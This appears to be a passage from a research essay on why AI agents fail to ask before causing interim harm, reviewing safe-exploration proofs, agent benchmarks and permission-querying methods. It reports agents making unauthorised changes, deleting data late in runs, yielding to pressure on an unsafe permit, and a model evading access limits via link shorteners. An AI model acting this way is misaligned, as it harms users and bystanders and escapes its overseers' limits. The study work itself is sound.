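| 0.9 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 25% |
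| 0.999 | 0.05% | 25% |

This is the fixed cut-off on rescaled values from the garden example, softened by chance.

A second mechanism doesn't depend on the horizon. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world until some event E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has never happened, the agent's experience can't count against that model. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids E or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time with a probability of at least

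1 − (1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the initial probability of that model. With β = 0.999 and w_E = 0.01, this is 90 percent. With w_E = 0.001 it is zero, so the guarantee is empty for events that take a long description to pick out, such as drilling while this particular nurse is asleep.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to −L, so after a run of good rewards it could lose much more from novelty than it could gain. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times for exploration. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent falls clearly short of the best mentor in only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, again judged from the agent's present history. Simple events can happen for the first time only while a mentor is in control.

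Under the published schedule, at step one million with γ = 0.99, exploration has a 1 percent chance of starting at each step and lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor would be in charge roughly 70 percent of the time. The safety trigger also weakens as the horizon grows, because these values are also multiplied by 1 − γ. Suppose L = 100 and the agent foresees one unavoidable reward of −100 at the next step, followed by rewards of 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the value from −9.1 to −0.01, so the agent no longer calls the mentor.

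Both designs protect against the first occurrence of a harm, whether or not the harm would be lasting. That suits catastrophes, which a careful mentor will never have caused. But people often cause one another noise, delay and disturbed sleep, so a mentor may well have done so while the agent was learning. Once the mentor has disturbed one neighbour by drilling in the afternoon, the guarantee no longer covers doing the same to the next neighbour, unless her case counts as a new event.

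## What language-model agents ask about and what they damage

The agents in these proofs ask because their algorithms require it. A language-model agent usually has only its training and a written instruction to go by. Several studies from 2026 measured how often such agents acted when they should have asked, and what they damaged.

### Guessing which email to forward

Suppose a user asks an assistant to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails from her with that subject. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests what agents do in such cases. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program counts the agent's changes that are not on the list, apart from bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read. For an ambiguous request the list is empty, so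 the agent has to ask before it changes anything.

Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They reached the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 percent. For example, when the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, four models also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, people outside the workspace could see the result.

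The 89.2 percent figure is slightly inflated. Ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so the program counts every run on them as a success. On the 156 clear tasks, the models reached the goal 86.1 percent of the time, and 4.1 percent of those successful runs included an unauthorised change.

The other 45 tasks were ambiguous, which gave 495 runs. The instructions told every model to ask a concise question instead of guessing. The models still made a change first in 192 runs, or 38.8 percent. They asked in 281 and did neither in the remaining 22. Where the ambiguity lay made a large difference:

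| Situation | Ambiguous tasks | Runs with a change before any question |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated email, event or ticket | 12 | 10.6% |
| Outside recipients within reach | 12 | 16.7% |
| Related records in several tools | 13 | 62.2% |
| Email thread, recurring series or linked tickets | 8 | 76.1% |

These 45 tasks come from only 11 templates, so a few unusual templates could account for part of the difference. Some of the guesses may also have been reasonable. When human annotators judged 13 of the ambiguous tasks, a majority agreed that 10 of them needed a question.

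Models that guessed less often tended to ask more needless questions, at least at the extremes. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed least, acting before asking in 20 percent of ambiguous tasks, but in 17.3 percent of clear tasks it asked a needless question and left the work undone. Gemini 3 Flash did that in only 2.6 percent of clear tasks, but it guessed in 40 percent of ambiguous ones.

The program checks every change, so it counts even those the agent later reverses. If an agent cancelled the wrong meeting and then restored it, the final calendar would look right, but the run would still count as a violation. SABENCH can therefore detect some interim harm, which most benchmarks miss. However, it doesn't measure how bad a change is. In all the ambiguous tasks, the only thing unclear is which email, event or ticket the user means, so these tasks don't test whether an agent would ask someone if they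 mind being disturbed.

### Finished tasks that leave damage

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, looked for tasks that agents complete correctly while doing harm. They started with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks. One model altered the instructions slightly, by leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for a harm that the new wording might cause. A second model then did the task. If it failed the task or did no harm, the first model revised the wording and the test, for up to five attempts in all. The search produced 1,046 tasks that an agent had completed while doing the harm, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that judge models rated highest.

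In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. The altered wording requires that running the script again not add the same content twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

Four agents stronger than any of the models used to build the benchmark then attempted the 150 tasks:

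| Agent | Completed | Completed with harm | Completed without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already done harm, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents do harm in ordinary work. They show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes. Human reviewers checked 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 84 percent of those 25 valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly.

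Most of the harms are lasting. About half of the tasks involve deleting or emptying files, and a third involve corrupting data in place. The tests check only the system's final state, so they would miss a file permission that the agent loosened and later restored, even if someone had read private files in the meantime.

The agents also had nobody to ask. If an agent stopped using its tools before submitting its work, it received an automatic message to continue using its best judgement. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents guess what a user would object to, and trying to ask would not have raised an agent's score.

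### Destruction late in a long run

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 recorded runs on terminal tasks, software repair and bioinformatics. Runs in the first two areas averaged about 30 steps, and some took as many as 200. The researchers looked for unsafe actions by scanning for keywords, then had a judge model review each candidate in the context of the whole run.

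This audit found 65 unsafe actions, so at most 2.6 percent of runs contained one. None was necessary for the task, 75 percent were irreversible, and in 97 percent of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The most common unsafe actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Many came late in a run, when the agent was short of disk space or of room in its context (the text it can take into account at once). One agent that ran out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

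Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two judge models reviewed them. Human annotators had labelled each step of these runs as incorrect if it led away from a solution and correct otherwise. More than half of the unsafe actions were in steps labelled correct, because an agent can delete someone's data and still finish the task.

In this study, "long-horizon" means that a task takes many steps, not that the agent gives much weight to distant consequences. Even in a long run, an agent that cares only about the final score has few steps left to consider near the end. The deleted experiment resembles the garden that never recovers, where an agent with a horizon below 20 steps tramples the plants even if it knows that people mind. An agent that planned for the months after the task would have had a reason to find out what was in the directory.

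Accumulated errors may also explain late damage. In software repair, agents got a step wrong 3 percent of the time after a correct step and 40 percent of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5 and 58 percent. When nothing visibly broke, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven, so they usually had no reason to ask for help with it.

The judge models also sorted 6,967 mistakes into a fixed list of 88 types. They never used the type for guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of seeking clarification. This is weak evidence that agents ask when they should, because these benchmarks supply a written task and automatic checks instead of a user who answers questions, so agents could hardly ask. The two judge models also often disagreed about the exact type of a mistake, and a bad guess could also count as a "false assumption", another type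 on the list.

### An assistant that weighs its questions

The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, called REVOIR, does have an explicit rule for asking. A language model proposes several possible intents behind a request and gives each a weight, and the assistant uses them to simulate the user's replies. It asks if

E[value of acting after the answer] − C(question) − C(answer) > value of acting now

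where C is the burden on the user of reading the question and writing the answer. The reward behind these values is

R = G(s, θ) − C(user's action, agent's action)

G scores how well the final state fits the user's hidden intent θ, so harm that doesn't change the final state can be counted only through C. C can include a penalty for taking the wrong action, but the agent knows all of C from the start.

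We calculated what this does to the garden example. Suppose the crossing leaves no mark on the final state. The designers could add the expected harm of 1 to C, but the agent would still cross, because the detour loses 2. Asking would be worth nothing, since no answer can change C, whereas the same answer was worth 0.8 in the original example. The planning horizon doesn't cause this difference, because the agent would ignore the question even if the task ended right after the crossing.

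One of the household tests comes close to this problem, because its simulated users' hidden preferences include serving drinks before food. The score counts the preferences that the final state satisfies, so asking about the order improves the assistant's score only if the final state records that order.

On the preferences that the test does measure, REVOIR beat the model that other researchers had trained to ask questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. In these comparisons, REVOIR could draw on examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it roughly matched the assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

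The penalty for asking was only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so a question was worth asking if its expected gain in satisfaction exceeded 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR asked few questions mainly because it estimated that most answers would make no difference to the result. That is sensible when the reward includes everything the user cares about, but the same rule makes the assistant just as confident in staying silent when the reward omits interim harm.

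REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. It values each question as if it would act immediately after getting the answer, and in the household test it asks all its questions before it starts work. This timing helps prevent interim harm, because the answers arrive before any damage is done. But the assistant has to think of every question at the start, so it cannot ask about a neighbour it first notices halfway through the job.

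Ordinary reasoning models ask less as their reasoning effort rises, and thinking longer did not make up for the lack of such a rule. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini's answers did not improve consistently with more effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer and used little of it to decide whether to ask.

A model can sometimes handle an ambiguous question by giving several answers instead of asking what the user meant. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise long answers, so this strategy scored well. An agent that has to forward one email or cross one garden can't hedge this way.

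More reasoning effort means more computation before the next move. The factual questions end with an answer, so there was no distant future to reason about, and the drop in questions should not be read as an effect of a longer planning horizon.

### Other reasons for not asking

All these results are consistent with agents asking too little about harm, but a long horizon has a more specific effect. When an agent can ask only a few questions, or uses a cut-off for asking that scales with the plan's total value, a longer horizon makes it drop questions about one-off harm while it keeps asking about recurring preferences. In these tests, the question the agent fails to ask doesn't compete with any question about a preference over a long steady state. Several simpler explanations would also account for the agent not asking.

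An agent may fail to notice that a request is ambiguous. This would explain why models in SABENCH guessed in 10.6 percent of runs when the target was isolated and in 76.1 percent when it was part of a thread or series, although the instruction to ask was the same. In a made-up example, an agent must forward one of two emails, where forwarding the wrong one does harm of 10 and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. The agent should ask if it gives the other email more than a 5 percent chance of being right. If it has barely considered that email and gives it 2 percent, it will not ask, whether it plans one day or ten years ahead.

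The variation in SABENCH is, if anything, weak evidence against the long-horizon explanation. The answer to a question about a recurring meeting can affect every later meeting, so a far-sighted agent should be especially likely to ask. Yet the group of tasks that includes recurring meetings had the most guessing. The evidence is weak because that group has only eight ambiguous tasks and also includes email threads and linked tickets.

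Agents may also notice the ambiguity but fail to follow the instruction to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* raises both possibilities but does not distinguish between them. In a further test on 115 of the tasks, three models were given a stricter prompt to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing something the user had not named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 percent, but the models also completed fewer tasks. The models can therefore ask more when the wording changes, but the stricter prompt specifies which actions require a question, so an agent no longer has to recognise an ambiguity or judge how much an answer is worth.

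Agents sometimes act unsafely because they give in to pressure, not because they missed an ambiguity. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user pressed the agent to go ahead with something unsafe. Judge models rated 47.1 percent of the episodes unsafe, and an explicit warning about the limits of the agent's authority lowered the rate for most types of risk. In one scenario, an agent read in the source records that a building still needed a fire-safety reinspection, but marked the permit as final after two more messages urging it to keep the work moving. Jia and colleagues did not count how often agents asked for confirmation.

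Some incidents outside simulations also involved obvious limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude got around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee, used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. A fee or an access token is a clear boundary, so an agent could have stopped there and asked. We can't tell from a collection of incidents whether a shorter planning horizon would have made any difference.

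How the agent is rewarded in training may matter more than any of this. Rahman and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for long tasks relies largely on rewards for the final outcome. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for passing a final test and no other reward. Asking a question then helps only if it raises the chance of passing. Asking about a harm the test does not cover does not increase the agent's expected reward, however long the harm lasts.

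This explanation accounts for the emptied file and the deleted experiment as well as the nurse's lost sleep. A long planning horizon doesn't, because it gives an agent more reason to avoid lasting damage. Most of the damage in these studies is lasting, so the results fit training on final outcomes, or a horizon that stops at the end of the task, better than a horizon that is too long. Neither study compared agents trained in different ways, so this is an inference.

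The explanations make different predictions about what an agent does when it has one question to ask:

| Explanation | One-off harm | Lasting damage | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon and scarce questions | asks about something recurring instead | asks, or avoids the damage unasked | fewer questions about one-off harm |
| Horizon that ends with the task | asks, if the harm falls within the task | ignores what comes after the task | more care about lasting damage |
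| Missed ambiguity | does not ask | does not ask | none |
| Poor instruction following | ignores the instruction to ask | ignores the instruction to ask | none |
| Training on final outcomes | asks only if the final test covers it | asks only if the final test covers it | none, if the test stays the same |

None of these studies both varies how far ahead the agent must plan and counts its questions by kind, which would be necessary to tell the explanations apart. A suitable test could use the garden example. The experimenters would give a language-model agent the chances and losses for both the garden and the heating, so that it could not miss the uncertainty. They would score the harm in the garden along with the benefit of the heating, allow one free question, and vary only whether the heating will run for 10, 100 or 1,000 days.

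Without discounting, the answer about the heating is worth 0.01 per day, so its value exceeds the garden answer's 0.8 after 80 days. An agent that ranks questions by their worth should ask about the garden in the 10-day version and about the heating in the other two. With two free questions, it should ask both in every version. If it still didn't ask about the garden, the limit on questions could not be the reason. An agent that had learned to disregard harm done while reaching a result would ask about the heating even in the 10-day version, where that answer is worth only 0.1.

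## Ways to make an agent ask about interim harm

An agent in the garden example may fail to ask about interim harm because other questions use up its budget, because it asks in the wrong order, or because it maximises an average that the harm doesn't affect. Each cause has a different fix. Designers can also forbid the agent from changing anything without permission, so that it does no harm even when it doesn't ask.

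### Reserving questions for one-off harms

If a shared budget leaves no room for the garden question, designers can reserve part of the budget for questions about one-off harms. The following calculation is original. With ten heating settings and five questions, reserving one question makes an agent with γ = 0.999 ask about four settings and the garden instead of five settings. It loses a setting answer worth 5.99 and gains a garden answer worth 0.80, which lowers its own score by about 5.2. If the designers allow a sixth question instead, the agent loses nothing, and the extra answer is worthwhile as long as the time the person spends answering is worth less than 0.80.

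Designers might accept the loss of 5.2 if the agent plans further ahead than the people it serves, or if the harm falls on a neighbour who doesn't benefit from the heating. Otherwise the reservation makes the plan worse by people's own standards.

The agent also has to know which questions it can use the reserve for. One test is whether the answer could raise the long-run average reward. If it couldn't, the agent can use the reserve. To choose between questions about two nearby gardens, it then compares the chance and size of the harm and the loss from each detour, and the horizon hardly matters. But one reserved question covers only one garden, so an agent that meets a new garden every week needs a reserve that renews every week.

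### Fixing the order and the ties

A reserve doesn't help if the agent uses it after crossing. Planning the order of the questions prevents this. It takes more computation but no more of the person's time.

The joint planner that Cohn and colleagues tested on the assembly task had to evaluate 382 possible beliefs for each state in which an answer could arrive. When it grouped beliefs with similar average rewards into 20 clusters, it did nearly as well with about 30 percent of the computation. This grouping should merge beliefs that differ only about heating before it merges beliefs that differ about the garden, because it compares rewards without multiplying them by the number of visits. A "yes" about the garden raises the expected harm from 1 to 10, while a heating answer changes a reward by only 0.02.

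For an agent that maximises its average reward, the remedy is to rank plans by gain and break ties by bias. In practice the agent estimates gains from data, so exact ties are rare and designers have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

That tolerance can help even when the agent can ask only one question. Suppose differences in gain below 0.02 per step count as ties. The heating answer adds only 0.01 per step, so the agent compares the bias parts, 0.8 for the garden and −0.01 for the heating, and asks about the garden. It then loses 0.01 at every later step, or 10 over 1,000 steps. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would ask about the heating instead.

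### No change without permission

Under a permission rule, the agent takes the detour unless someone tells it that crossing the garden is fine, whereas in the original example it crosses unless someone tells it not to. Without an answer, it now loses 2 instead of an expected 1. With an answer, it still loses 0.2 on average, so the value of an answer rises from 0.8 to 1.8 at every γ.

With one free question in all, the two agents behave as follows:

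| Horizon | Agent without the rule | Agent that needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | asks about the garden | asks about the garden |
| 100 steps | asks about the heating and crosses | asks about the garden |
| 1,000 steps | asks about the heating and crosses | asks about the heating and takes the detour |

The heating question overtakes the garden question at 181 steps instead of 81. Beyond that point the agent again skips the garden question, but it does no harm there. The detour is unnecessary nine times in ten, and the agent scores it 1 lower than crossing on average.

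If there is no detour, the rule gives a far-sighted agent more reason to ask. Suppose the agent can reach the heating system only through the garden. Without permission it earns nothing, so at γ = 0.999 the answer is worth 0.9 × 499.5, or about 450.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out such a rule in full in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They describe the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows it may change some features and must not change others, and it treats any feature it is unsure about as locked. It then looks for the best plan that keeps every locked feature at its starting value throughout.

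This condition also covers temporary changes. A robot that opens a locked door and closes it again has broken the rule, even though a penalty for lost options would be close to zero. The discount factor can't weaken the condition, because the number of forbidden visits must be exactly zero. Zhang, Durfee and Singh also discuss "revertible" features, which the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end. This exception is dangerous for interim harm, because the nurse still loses her sleep if her bedroom isn't quiet again until evening.

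### Choosing which permission to ask for

Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the agent may interrupt the person once, with a question about at most k features. It chooses them in four steps:

1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that it may change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the plan changes.
2. It locks different combinations of those features and plans again, until no new ones appear. Only features that some best plan would change are worth asking about.
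3. For each set of k such features, it works out the maximum regret, which is the most that a different question could have gained over this one, whatever the person permits.
4. It asks about the set with the smallest maximum regret.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a room with a carpet, three doors and three boxes. One box and one door aren't on any route the robot would choose, so it doesn't ask about them.

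A long horizon still affects which permission the agent requests. In an original variation on the garden example, the agent needs permission to switch the heating from X to Y, which would earn 0.02 more per step. With k = 1, the maximum regret is 0.02γ/(1 − γ) if it asks about the garden and 2 if it asks about the heating. Once the horizon exceeds 101 steps, it therefore asks about the heating and takes the detour.

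Zhang, Durfee and Singh ran 1,500 trials in a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, any of which the robot might be forbidden to dirty. Their algorithm always found the question with the smallest maximum regret. A greedy method that added carpets to the question one at a time often did as well when the question covered only a few, and almost any question was good when it covered nearly all ten. The algorithm's advantage was largest with questions about four of ten relevant carpets. Trips took at most ten steps and rewards weren't discounted, so the trials didn't test what happens when permissions for a long steady state compete with permissions for a single crossing.

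A badly chosen question can make the agent's plan less efficient but not less safe, because safety depends on the locked features. The agent can therefore use rough shortcuts to choose its questions.

The 2018 method starts from a plan that is already safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case in which every known route changes some feature that the agent doesn't know whether it may change. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that there is none. Suppose it has two routes, one that changes features A and B and another that changes A and C. The chance of permission is 50 percent for A and 60 percent for each of the others. An agent that pursues the route most likely to be safe asks about B or C first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with A, which both routes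 change, takes 1.7.

Finding the exact best order of questions takes a lot of computation, because each relevant feature can be unknown, free or locked, which gives about 4.8 million combinations for 14 features. In tests with 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question. Two shortcuts, which favour features whose answers settle the most about the remaining plans, needed nearly as few questions and much less computation.

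An agent can also interrupt less often by covering several matters in one question. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that offers a person k options and asks which is best. They show that the agent loses nothing by offering only complete plans. It can start with the plan that currently looks best, then keep adding the plan that most raises the expected value of the person's favourite until it has k. If no plan has a negative value, the resulting question has at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best question's expected value, or 75 percent for two options.

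In the garden example, two options aren't enough for a far-sighted agent, because it offers two plans that both cross the garden and differ only in the heating. With four options (crossing or detour, each with heating setting X or Y), the agent can learn both preferences from a single question, whatever its horizon, but the person has to compare four plans instead of two. In the tests, choosing the options carefully mattered most when there were few of them.

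### Learning a penalty for side effects

People can answer yes-or-no permission questions, but they can also correct a robot, rank two actions or demonstrate a better one. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose both where to ask and in what form. They define negative side effects as immediate, undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out, so the definition includes temporary harm.

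The agent groups similar situations into clusters and asks about a sample from each. In the next round, it asks more about the clusters where the last answers differed most from its predictions. It then picks a form of feedback, favouring those that people are likely to give, that take little effort and that have left few errors in its predictions. A bonus for rarely used forms keeps it from settling on one too early. The agent uses the answers to learn to predict whether an action has no side effect, a mild one (penalty 5) or a severe one (penalty 10), and adds these penalties to its task.

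Neither choice depends on the planning horizon. Every cluster also gets at least one query per round, which works like a small reserved allowance. If gardens form their own cluster, heating questions can't take every query. Once the agent has learned a penalty of 10 for crossing, it takes the detour at every γ.

In four simulated domains, the method kept side-effect penalties about as low as the alternatives did, or lower. In a city navigation task, where the robot could damage grass, the average travel cost was about 49, with a standard error of about 14, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew them all from the start. Corrections taught the robot fastest, but they require a person to watch constantly.

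The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, and the tests used simulated feedback or recordings of people playing a game. It also starts by assuming that every action is harmless, which is the opposite of a permission rule. The agent will cross any garden it reaches until it learns that doing so is harmful, so it has to ask its questions in a training phase, before it can harm anyone.

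### Asking about what people taught poorly

A robot can also look for gaps in what people have already shown it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. Across the demonstrations, the cup passes a nearby laptop at widely varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to attend to. It treats large variation in a feature, here the distance from the laptop, as a sign of poor teaching, then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations.

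In October 2026, the same researchers replaced the new demonstrations with easier questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot show two movements and ask which the person prefers. Before it chooses the pair, it revises its beliefs about how much each feature matters:

- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For poorly taught features, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
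- For features that a language model judges irrelevant, it assumes a weight close to zero.

The robot then asks the question it expects to learn the most from, which will usually be about a poorly taught feature. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

In simulation, the revised beliefs raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard preference learning. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8 percent, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the result, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the participants their goals. The robot already had information on which features had been poorly taught, so the study didn't test whether it could find those gaps itself.

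When a person compares whole runs, differences in the heating can outweigh differences in the garden. To learn the person's preferences about the garden, a robot can show two runs with the same heating. The answer will then be about the garden, however long the runs are.

The agent still has to learn how the harm compares with the loss from the detour. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but results later got worse because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to balance it against the others. For example, if a person says only that they dislike the crossing, the agent can't tell whether avoiding it is worth a loss of 2.

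The robot may also miss one-off harms when it searches for gaps. If no demonstration came near the garden, the relevant feature hardly varied, and the robot could mistake it for one it had been taught well.

### Needless questions and tired people

One objection to permission rules is that they make an agent ask about things nobody minds, and in the garden example they do. Under the rule, the answer is worth (1 − p) × 2, where p is the chance that people mind, so it is worth most when they almost certainly don't. At p = 0.001, the answer is worth 1.998 to an agent with the rule and 0.008 to one without it, even though 999 people in 1,000 would tell the agent to go ahead.

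Leaving out irrelevant features removes some of these questions. In the 2020 tests by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent needed about three questions or fewer on average to find a safe route among 10 to 14 carpets, or to determine that none existed. But the tests involved no people and measured the burden by counting questions.

Merker and colleagues asked each participant to compare 80 pairs of movements. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload, but choosing better questions without explaining them did not change the workload. Participants reported much less physical effort than an earlier group who had guided the robot's arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard questionnaire). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature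 when they wanted to balance several.

These results suggest that people tolerate a short series of well-explained questions. They don't show how people would react to months of permission requests, which they might start approving without reading.

### Permission in language-model agents

A prompt can give a language-model agent a similar default. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses a prompt instructing the agent to quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions, or if it needs more information to act safely. An agent that quits does no further harm but leaves the task unfinished, whereas the agent in the garden can still take the detour.

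Training can undo such a rule. *Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026) describes a customer-service agent whose reward depended only on the final state of a database, so the agent lost no reward by skipping confirmation. The researchers tested what happened when they hid the user's "yes" to a request for confirmation. Before training, a small model asked again 74 percent of the time and went ahead 18 percent of the time. After training with users who expressed themselves fully, it went ahead 78 percent of the time.

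Punishing bad actions may not be enough to make an agent start asking again. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small agents on examples of actions they should not take. None of the versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. Earlier work found that agents need examples of good clarifying questions.

### Harms the agent has not represented

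All these remedies require the agent to be able to represent the harm. If it gives the harm in the garden zero probability, it expects to gain nothing from asking about it, so it won't use a reserved question on the garden or ask that question earlier. Ranking questions by bias doesn't help either, because the agent's calculation of the bias also leaves out the harm.

A permission rule requires less foresight, because the agent only needs to have the state of the garden on its list of features. It doesn't need to imagine why anyone would object. At p = 0 the answer is still worth 2 under the rule. But if the list includes carpets, doors and boxes and leaves out noise, the robot can drill beside the nurse's bedroom without changing a locked feature. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that the agent has a complete model of its world. Merker and colleagues also start from a given list of features,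 and if the language model wrongly judges a feature irrelevant, the robot will probably not ask about it.

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) addresses harms that can't be expressed in the agent's description of a single moment. People label complete past runs as harmless or as mildly, moderately or severely harmful, and a neural network learns to recognise the harmful patterns. The agent then has to keep the share of runs in each harmful category below a limit. One bad afternoon makes the whole run count as harmful, however long the run is.

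But the network can learn only from differences that appear in the recorded states and actions, and people can label a run only after it has happened. Unless the runs are simulated, the first nurse will already have lost sleep by the time the agent has a reason to ask the second nurse.
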